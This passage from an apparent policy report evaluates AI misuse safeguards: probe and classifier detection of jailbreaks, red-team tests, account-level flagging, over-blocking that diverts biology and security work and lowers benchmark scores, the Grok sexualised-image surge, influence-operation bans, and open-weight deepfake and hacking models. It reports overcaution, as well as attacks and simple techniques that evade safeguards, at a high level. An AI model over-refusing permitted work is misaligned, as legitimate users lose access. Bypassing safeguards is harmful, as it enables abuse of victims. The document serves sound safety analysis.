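| Attack: rewritten by an AI model to evade detection | 58% | 79% | 66% |

The probe was about as accurate as the full language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. But each classifier's detection rate depended on the kind of attack. The probe, for example, caught nearly all of one kind and little more than half of another. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They screened only requests, so an output classifier might catch some of what the probe missed.

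Small design choices also had large effects. The simplest probe, which averaged its scores over the whole prompt, missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, probably because a few harmful sentences barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Testing it only on short requests would not have revealed this failure. The selected probe instead relies on the most suspicious short passage.

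Like Anthropic, the researchers got good results by combining a check that uses little compute with one that uses a lot. A language model classified the requests for which the probe's result was uncertain, about 8% of the total. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Google has since put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini.

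People asking legitimate security questions would bear most of the burden of false positives. They would set off the probe about ten times as often as programmers, who would rarely notice it. The researchers chose this deliberately when they set the threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 10 times worse than a missed attack and 25 times worse than a false alarm on a harmless security question.

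### How test attackers differ from real ones

In some ways, the people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers had an easier task than a real misuser. In the public demonstration, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real misuser might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. A company defending a live service could watch for people who repeatedly triggered its classifiers and fix each weakness as it appeared.

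The grading may also have exaggerated the testers' success. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best submissions to the prize programme relied on a milder version of the question or on very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right terms. They think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

In other ways, the tests were too easy on the classifiers. Testers could collect a prize for answers with half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so they had little reason to keep going. A government or a determined criminal group might spend far longer than a hobbyist and would not report what it found. Automated tests mostly measure resistance to known methods. The 95% figure therefore applies to a particular set of attacks in early 2025, and a new method could succeed far more often until the company noticed it.

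Developers organised all of these tests. Outside bodies also test classifiers, but they do not always publish the results. Anthropic said, according to Poireault, that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had called the safeguards on Fable 5 "extraordinarily strong", but that description includes no detection or false-positive rate. The tests of the Claude and Gemini classifiers covered only text, and classifiers for images may do worse. For instance, the most sensitive detector of children that Creţu and colleagues tried wrongly flagged 35% of pictures showing only adults.

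Even a perfect test of one service would not measure how many blocked users switch to other tools. If classifiers on Claude detected 95% of attempted misuse, Anthropic could be preventing nearly all of it or moving most of it elsewhere.

### When misuse is rare

Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are misuse, and that its filter detects 95% of misuse and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. The filter blocks 950 of the misuse requests and misses 50. It also blocks 9,999 legitimate requests, so fewer than one in ten of its 10,949 blocks are correct.

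The company can accept this if a block wastes only a minute of an innocent user's time. But it could not reasonably ban or report people based on a single flag, because it would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Looking at accounts gives it much better evidence.

Suppose that the requests come from 100,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and that 50 of these accounts are responsible for all the misuse, with 20 harmful requests each. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that an innocent user gets exactly k false flags is:

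P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 100. About 9.5% of innocent users get at least one false flag, but only 0.015% get three or more. A misuser who makes 20 harmful requests is almost certain to get more than three.

| Flags before staff review an account | Misusers reviewed | Innocent users reviewed | Share of reviews that find misuse |
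|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | About 9,500 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 50 | About 460 | 10% |
| 3 | 50 | About 15 | 77% |
| 4 | 50 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

Nine out of ten requests the filter flagged were harmless, but about three-quarters of the accounts with three flags belong to misusers. Suspending accounts also stops some of the misuse that the filter misses. If the company suspends each misuser at the third correct flag, each will have got an average of 0.16 harmful requests past the filter by then. Across 50 misusers, about 8 harmful requests get through, compared with 50 if the company blocks requests but never suspends anyone.

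Checking each account for repeated harmful requests works only if misusers keep using the same account. If 1,000 harmful requests came from 1,000 different accounts, no account would stand out. This method also does little against misuse that takes only one request, so it should work better against someone seeking help with a long technical project than against someone who wants a single fake image.

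The assumption that mistakes are independent is also too generous, because a filter tends to flag the same innocent people repeatedly. If 200 of the innocent accounts belong to security professionals, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of their requests, about 176 of those accounts will get three or more flags. Staff who review every account with that many flags will see 50 misusers, 176 security professionals and 15 other innocent people, so only about one review in five will find misuse. They may be able to clear a professional by reading the account's history, but this takes time and intrudes on the person's privacy.

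### Over-blocking and access for vetted users

A cautious developer may block many harmless requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its classifier diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the number of biology requests diverted fell by about 85%, but that the company still blocked research, in fields such as virology and toxicology, that could help with weapons as well as medicine.

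A further reduction came in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong. If the safeguards are equally strong and the requests were similar, more than half of the previous blocks had prevented no misuse. However, blocks would also fall if a classifier missed more misuse, so a developer needs to publish the detection rate too to show that it has improved the classifier and not just loosened it.

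Blocking can also affect work unrelated to the forbidden subject. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the same weights, so any consistent difference in their scores came from the safeguards. According to the software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to security. This is an unusually direct measurement of how much a use-level restriction reduces performance for legitimate users. With data filtering, a developer would have to train a second model to make the same comparison.

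Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are likewise one model under two sets of access rules. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three access tiers for security professionals, who get more capable models and fewer blocks than the public. The company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

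If Anthropic had removed hacking skills from the underlying model, it would have had to train a second model to give defenders Mythos. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a restricted database to supply missing knowledge, but that would probably work less well for a practical skill such as finding vulnerabilities.

Vetting can make the controls on everyone else more accurate too. In the example with 200 security professionals, moving them to a separate tier would leave 50 misusers and 15 innocent people with three or more flags, and the share of reviews that find misuse would return to 77%. However, a vetted account is more valuable to steal, and a dishonest applicant who passes the checks faces fewer blocks. Students and independent researchers may also find it harder than established companies to prove that their work is legitimate. Those who can't would remain in the public tier, where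 most of the classifiers' mistakes involve people like them.

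## What happened when hosted services restricted use

Tests of classifiers measure how a safeguard handles requests chosen by researchers. In January 2026 the social media platform X restricted an image editor that people were already misusing on a vast scale. The images were public, so outsiders could compare images from before and after the restriction.

The editor was part of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph on X, mention Grok's account and ask for a change, and the account would post the altered picture publicly.

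### The surge and the restrictions

In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's separate website. On X, requests to undress people increased through December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok's X account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8. That was about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

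On January 3 Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X left the tool open to everyone until January 8, or January 9 by some accounts, when it limited image generation on the platform to paying users. The separate Grok app still let people make images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

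*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Mahima Kapoor, 2026) describes two of the technical blocks that X announced on January 14. One stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. The other, a geoblock, stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such pictures are illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok entirely, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation.

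### How many images were sexualised

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days from December 29. Using an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. CCDH extrapolated from these counts to totals of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

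CCDH used a broad definition of sexualized images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it covered photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids, so Musk's bikini picture would probably have counted. CCDH did not examine the prompts, so it could not tell whether the images were altered photographs of real people or pictures of invented ones, or whether anyone had consented.

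Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether each image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

An earlier sample gave a figure between these two. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 images that the account had generated from December 25 to January 1. Google's Gemini model labelled 53% of them as showing someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. The three figures measure slightly different things, but all three show that sexualised images were a large part of what people used the tool for.

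The number of images of children is much less certain. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud looked through the images that Gemini had labelled as showing someone aged 18 or younger and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% of CCDH's. The dates and definitions differed, so neither figure disproves the other, but chance alone would not explain the gap. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. That overstates the evidence, because CCDH's figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and a picture of a child in swimwear is not always illegal.

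Bouchaud also provides indirect evidence about consent. Of the posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person asking had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions as well as image requests, but they make it likely that most people whose photographs Grok altered had not requested the changes.

### What fell and what did not

AI Forensics measured the account's output again on January 13 and 14. The share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%.

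| What was measured | Before the restrictions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire | 53% | Under 10% (January 13–14) |
| Images on X requested by verified users | 22% | Nearly all |
| Sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample that were still on X | – | 29% (January 15) |
| Reporters' requests for sexualised images that the Grok chatbot met | Not tested | 45 of 55 (January 14–16), then 29 of 43 (January 27–28) |

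The total number of images also fell. If paying users had kept making as many as before, the limit alone would have cut the total by about 78%. Combined with the drop from 53% to 10%, this would leave only about 4% of the earlier volume of images of people in minimal attire. The estimate is rough because paying users may have changed their habits, but it suggests a very large reduction within two weeks.

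It is harder to tell which restriction caused the fall. The share had already fallen by the time X announced its technical blocks, so X may have introduced some of them earlier. Paying users may also have made fewer such requests because X could identify them more easily. There was also no similar platform without restrictions to show how quickly the craze would have faded by itself. However, Conger and colleagues found that after the blocks the account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, which a loss of interest among users would not explain. It still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so the block was fairly narrow.

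The restrictions did much less outside the public account. Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often telling it that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The drop could easily be chance in samples this small. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. They did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so their results do not measure how Grok handled the most serious requests.

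AI Forensics found more explicit material among 2,000 conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content it analysed showed nudity or sexual activity, and some showed people who might have been minors. The organisation reported that on January 20 people could still use Grok to generate sexualised images of individuals.

Blocking new images also does not remove those already in circulation. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Even after a post was removed, anyone with the image's direct address could still view it.

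### Whether X could have acted sooner

The Reuters reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. Rival companies therefore already had controls that could stop these requests. X greatly reduced the problem on its own platform within about a week of deciding to act, without first having to train a new model on filtered data. This is good evidence that the lack of controls in December was a choice, or at least neglect, rather than a technical limit.

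Vergnolle reaches the same conclusion from the company's records. X has published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, but did not assess Grok in any of them. In one, it rated the spread of CSAM on the platform as a "low risk item". She also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Her article is a commentary arguing for stricter enforcement, but rival chatbots' refusals independently support her main point.

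Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that in November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued over the images, X blamed users who had deliberately broken its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". X's statement concerned sexual images of minors made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, and some of those users may well have had to work around a safeguard. But that explanation does not fit the public account, where AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough.

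Regulators examined the case for the rest of the year. In June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced that xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards and that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). The companies had added safeguards since January and agreed to send the commissioner regular evidence that they work, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. The commissioner still found X in breach and said the new measures should have been in place "at the outset", according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

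Ofcom had reached no finding about the Grok images by mid-October. It says in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) that it has narrowed the case to illegal content and has not yet decided whether there are grounds for a provisional notice. It has also said that, because of how the law treats chatbots, it cannot currently investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service, which X's restrictions affected least.

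### Where blocked users may have gone

All of these measurements cover only activity on the service itself. A person who could no longer use the account on X could open the Grok app, pay for a subscription or find a nudification tool. Nobody followed individual users to see how many did.

Alternatives were available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, describes users who request sexual images of real people and others who make them. It attributes part of the growing threat to image and video models such as Stable Diffusion and Wan. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X itself goes well beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. He adds that X blocked his organisation's attempt to research it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026)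 states its conclusion in its title, so blocking an image on X did not necessarily prevent someone from making it elsewhere.

But the surge suggests that many users did not move to other tools. The number of images rose 14-fold in little more than a week, after a celebrity's joke, on a platform people were already using. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users. Most of them had probably not been looking for a nudification tool in early December, and people who misuse a tool mainly because it is in front of them are less likely to search for another. However, some of them may have learned from the craze that such tools exist.

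Switching to a private tool may also change the harm. On X, the altered picture appeared publicly, often in reply to the victim's own post. Someone who makes the same picture in an app has to decide to share it. The victim suffers less if the picture is never shared, although one made in private can still be used for blackmail or passed around a school. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok posted over 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, though videos and still images are not equivalent.

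X's restrictions probably prevented a lot of casual abuse and public humiliation, even if every determined misuser found another tool. No one has measured whether the restrictions stopped determined misusers.

### Enforcing terms of service

X's rules already applied to AI-generated content, and xAI's terms made users responsible for what they generated. Neither these rules nor Musk's January 3 warning stopped the surge. Rules deter people only if they expect enforcement, and the tens of thousands of users who broke these rules in public every day had little reason to expect it.

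In July, xAI sued a user who had generated sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). One lawsuit is serious for the defendant, but other users still face only a tiny risk of being sued. Companies more often enforce their terms by banning accounts, which is quick and needs no court.

Since early 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the misuse it finds. They mostly concern organised groups, such as propagandists and scammers, rather than individuals making fake images. The OpenAI *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. Much of the work they gave ChatGPT was clerical. They asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and they had it extract usernames, remove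 links and format data for worksheets.

A classifier that checked these requests one at a time would have had little basis for blocking them. The users exposed the operation over a longer period, partly by asking ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed details of it. OpenAI's investigators also connected the activity to posts on X. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that misuse is easier to identify afterwards, from context, than from a single prompt.

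Refusals and investigations can also complement each other. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which led OpenAI to conclude that the effort was large and sustained. The reports showed that the operations extended far beyond ChatGPT.

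OpenAI has continued to find such campaigns. In August, it announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a cluster of Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

### Why counts of bans do not measure prevention

Banned operators may return or use other services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that came back to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption and used it to write prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports more generally that the people behind such campaigns seldom limit themselves to one platform, and combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. A ban removes only one of these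 tools, and an operator who used ChatGPT to format worksheets can replace it in minutes.

How much a ban prevents depends on three quantities:

Misuse prevented = accounts banned × harmful requests each would still have made × share of that misuse not replaced elsewhere

Suppose that every misuser would make 60 harmful requests if left alone. One company bans 1,000 accounts, each after its 50th harmful request, and 80% of the remaining misuse continues through new accounts or other services. It prevents 1,000 × 10 × 0.2 = 2,000 harmful requests. A second company bans only 200 accounts, but does so after the first harmful request, and half of the remaining misuse continues elsewhere. It prevents 200 × 59 × 0.5 = 5,900. The second company has one-fifth as many bans and prevents nearly three times as much misuse. (These figures are invented, because developers publish only the first of the three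 quantities, if that.)

Changes in the number of bans over time are just as hard to interpret. If a company bans twice as many accounts as it did the year before, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. The count also leaves out operations that nobody detects, and the most careful operators are probably overrepresented among them. A ban that stops a campaign of convincing forged documents prevents more harm than one that stops comments nobody reads, but both count equally in the total.

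Other enforcement figures have similar problems. xAI reports AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. According to Harrison Dupré, the centre has said that more than 90% of xAI's reports lacked key information and were useless to it. If xAI used its number of reports as a measure of enforcement, it would mostly be counting reports that could not help find an offender.

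Bans still have some value because they use up the operator's time, and a published investigation can alert other platforms and the intended audience. A company could measure prevention by reviewing a random sample of conversations at regular intervals and publishing the share that broke its rules, along with how often banned operators returned. AI Forensics was able to do something like this sampling for Grok on X because the account posted its images publicly, but only the developer has the data for private chats.

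## What happens after model weights are released

X could restrict Grok within days because the model ran on servers that X and xAI controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) stresses that this loss of control is permanent, because people can copy the model, pass it on and run it unmonitored.

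The standard example is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI first released publicly in August 2022. The software came with a safety filter, a separate program that checked each finished picture and blanked out those it judged to be sexual. Because the filter was separate from the weights, people who ran the model on their own computers could leave it out. It still spared ordinary users from sexual images they had not asked for, but it could not stop anyone who wanted them. For the second version, three months later, the company turned to filtering the training data, a safeguard that users could not simply switch off.

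### Altered models that depict real people

People soon used the published weights to make their own versions. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the versions built to depict real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, two model-sharing sites. Most were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files that change what a model produces without changing its original weights. A user downloads the main model once and can then add a file for each person they want to depict. A user can make one of these files with as few as 20 pictures and a good home computer.

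The researchers collected the public details of every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Some of the models' subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The 100 most popular models accounted for only about 10% of the downloads, so removing them would have left most of the supply. Uploads were more concentrated. One user had posted 975 models, while the half of uploaders who had posted only one contributed about 4% of the total. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could ban the models' creators. That would slow the arrival of new models but would not affect copies already on other people's computers.

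Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released a better open-weight image generator, Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Stable Diffusion had already been available for two years, so the jump is some evidence that users did not consider the older model good enough for making fake images. However, some of the new uploads may have been Flux models of people whom users could already depict with Stable Diffusion, so the number of potential victims may have grown more slowly than the number of models.

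The study cannot show how many sexual images people made. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models and relied on names, tags and descriptions. About 15% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", but very few had the tags "nude" or "nsfw", perhaps because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid explicit tags. One download can lead to thousands of images or none, and the count leaves out files that people exchanged privately.

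### Rules and payments on model-sharing sites

Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, leaving out those with few downloads.

| Model and site | Variants examined | Built to depict a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) |
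| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

Hugging Face banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Civitai's rules focused on the pictures shown on the site, so a creator could comply by advertising a model with clothed pictures, whatever the model could produce once downloaded. This difference in rules may explain part of the gap between the two sites, but they also attract different users, and for Civitai the researchers counted only LoRAs, the usual format for depicting a particular person. Even with Hugging Face's stricter rule, about one in seven of the Flux variants there depicted a real person.

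Civitai was more effective at keeping out models made to depict children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there that were designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. This suggests that sites distributing altered models can police them when they try.

In May 2025 Civitai banned content depicting real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a headline from the news site 404 Media that called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of nonconsensual AI pornography. The ban probably made models for producing this pornography harder to find, but users had already downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and those copies still work.

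*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* reports that Civitai also lost mainstream payment processors and turned to cryptocurrency. The paper lists this among several cases in which websites found other sources of money, and it describes the deterrent effect of such pressure as limited. Many uploaders had little income to lose. By the end of 2024, the celebrity models had earned only about $1,500 in tips on Civitai, or roughly four cents per model.

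Some creators may earn more by taking requests. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines Civitai's "bounties", public requests that offer a reward. On some bounties for a real person's likeness, a notice permits only non-sexual images and non-commercial use, and explains how that person can ask for the bounty's removal. The notice may deter some requests, but victims have to find the page before they can object, and Civitai can't see what a user later does with the finished model.

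### Tools used to make CSAM

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to remove it. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes LoRAs as driving the rapid spread of AI-generated CSAM. The files are small, easy to share and usable without an internet connection, so removing one from a website achieves little once offenders have copied it. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, some made to imitate known victims of abuse. Civitai's controls may have kept models like these away from the wider public, but dedicated offenders could still get them from the forum.

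A LoRA works only with the weights of the model it modifies, so offenders can use one on their own computers only if someone has released or leaked those weights. But offenders also use nudification tools and chatbots, and the IWF reports that a single application can now produce abusive images with minimal effort. It is unclear what share of the material comes from open-weight models. Analysts can sometimes use information stored with an image to identify the model and LoRA that made it, but offenders can delete that information.

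The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic CSAM in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the yearly totals include videos, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. That drop may reflect what the analysts came across more than how much offenders produced.

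### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Developers can also try to keep some control through a licence. The first Stable Diffusion licence allowed people to alter the model and build products with it, but forbade uses such as exploiting children and harassing people. Anyone who passed on the model or an altered version had to impose the same restrictions, so in principle the licence bound people who had never dealt with Stability AI.

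To enforce such a licence, the developer has to know who broke it. When xAI sued a user over sexualised images in July 2026, it could use records from its own service, but Stability AI had no records of what people made at home. The enforcement that Hawkins and colleagues document came from the sites that host altered models. These sites can at least delete files from their own servers.

A licence should work better against businesses than against people who make fake images in private. A company that sells an app built on an open-weight model has a name, customers and assets, so the model's developer can find it and threaten to sue.

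Some developers impose no restrictions on use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, under the MIT licence, which does not forbid any kind of use. Restrictions also conflict with the usual meaning of open source. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), the Open Source Initiative's definition says a licence must not restrict the fields in which the software can be used.

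### Testing Kimi K3's hacking skills

Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. They used two main tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

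| Result | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

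Kimi K3 was thus much weaker than the leading US models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The evaluators had switched off the safeguards around the US models to measure their full ability, so the last column does not show how much help an ordinary customer would get. A misuser needs a capable model that does not refuse, so Kimi K3 may be more useful than a stronger model whose classifiers block the request.

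A model that succeeds once in ten attempts could also be enough for an attacker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. A company hosting the model might notice someone attacking a network 22 times, but nobody monitors a private copy. The 10% figure is very rough because it is based on one success in ten attempts. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-protected real one because no staff defended it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the evaluators gave the model its initial access.

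Other open-weight models have had similarly weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of the model's successor, GLM-5.3, by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards.

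The delay does not seem to have been enough. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the new safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding is consistent with that of UK AISI, which met little resistance from safeguards when it tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even if Z.ai had made the refusals much stronger, users with the weights could have weakened them by fine-tuning.

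### How much time withholding weights buys

How much a developer achieves by withholding a model's weights depends on how long it takes another developer to publish an equally capable model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using a combined score from many tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, 2026, was level with Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

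Other organisations have used different tests. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the overall gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI also has a separate measure for hacking, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used to assess GLM-5.3 in October. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from those with secret questions.

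| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
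| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The sources disagree partly because they measure the lag up to different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the six-to-seven-month figure. GLM-5.3 scores between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, and the figure measures the lag from those releases to October. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights in August, when the lag was about four to six months, close to the British estimate. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

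Open-weight models lag further behind on secret tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers prepare for the public tests or because the questions have ended up in the training data. If so, the lag on secret tests is a better guide to how these models would perform on unfamiliar tasks. But a lag in test scores may exaggerate the difference for attackers, because open-weight models can be cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker could make nearly twice as many attempts with the open-weight model for the same money.

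It is not clear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI estimated the overall lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but the British institute found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured during most of 2025.

These figures describe what the leading closed developers gain when they all withhold their weights. A single lower-ranked company may have less effect. If Moonshot had withheld the weights of K3.1 Pro, people could still have downloaded Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on December 3. Moonshot's release therefore shortened the overall lag by at most 84 days, and by less if a third open-weight model lay between the two.

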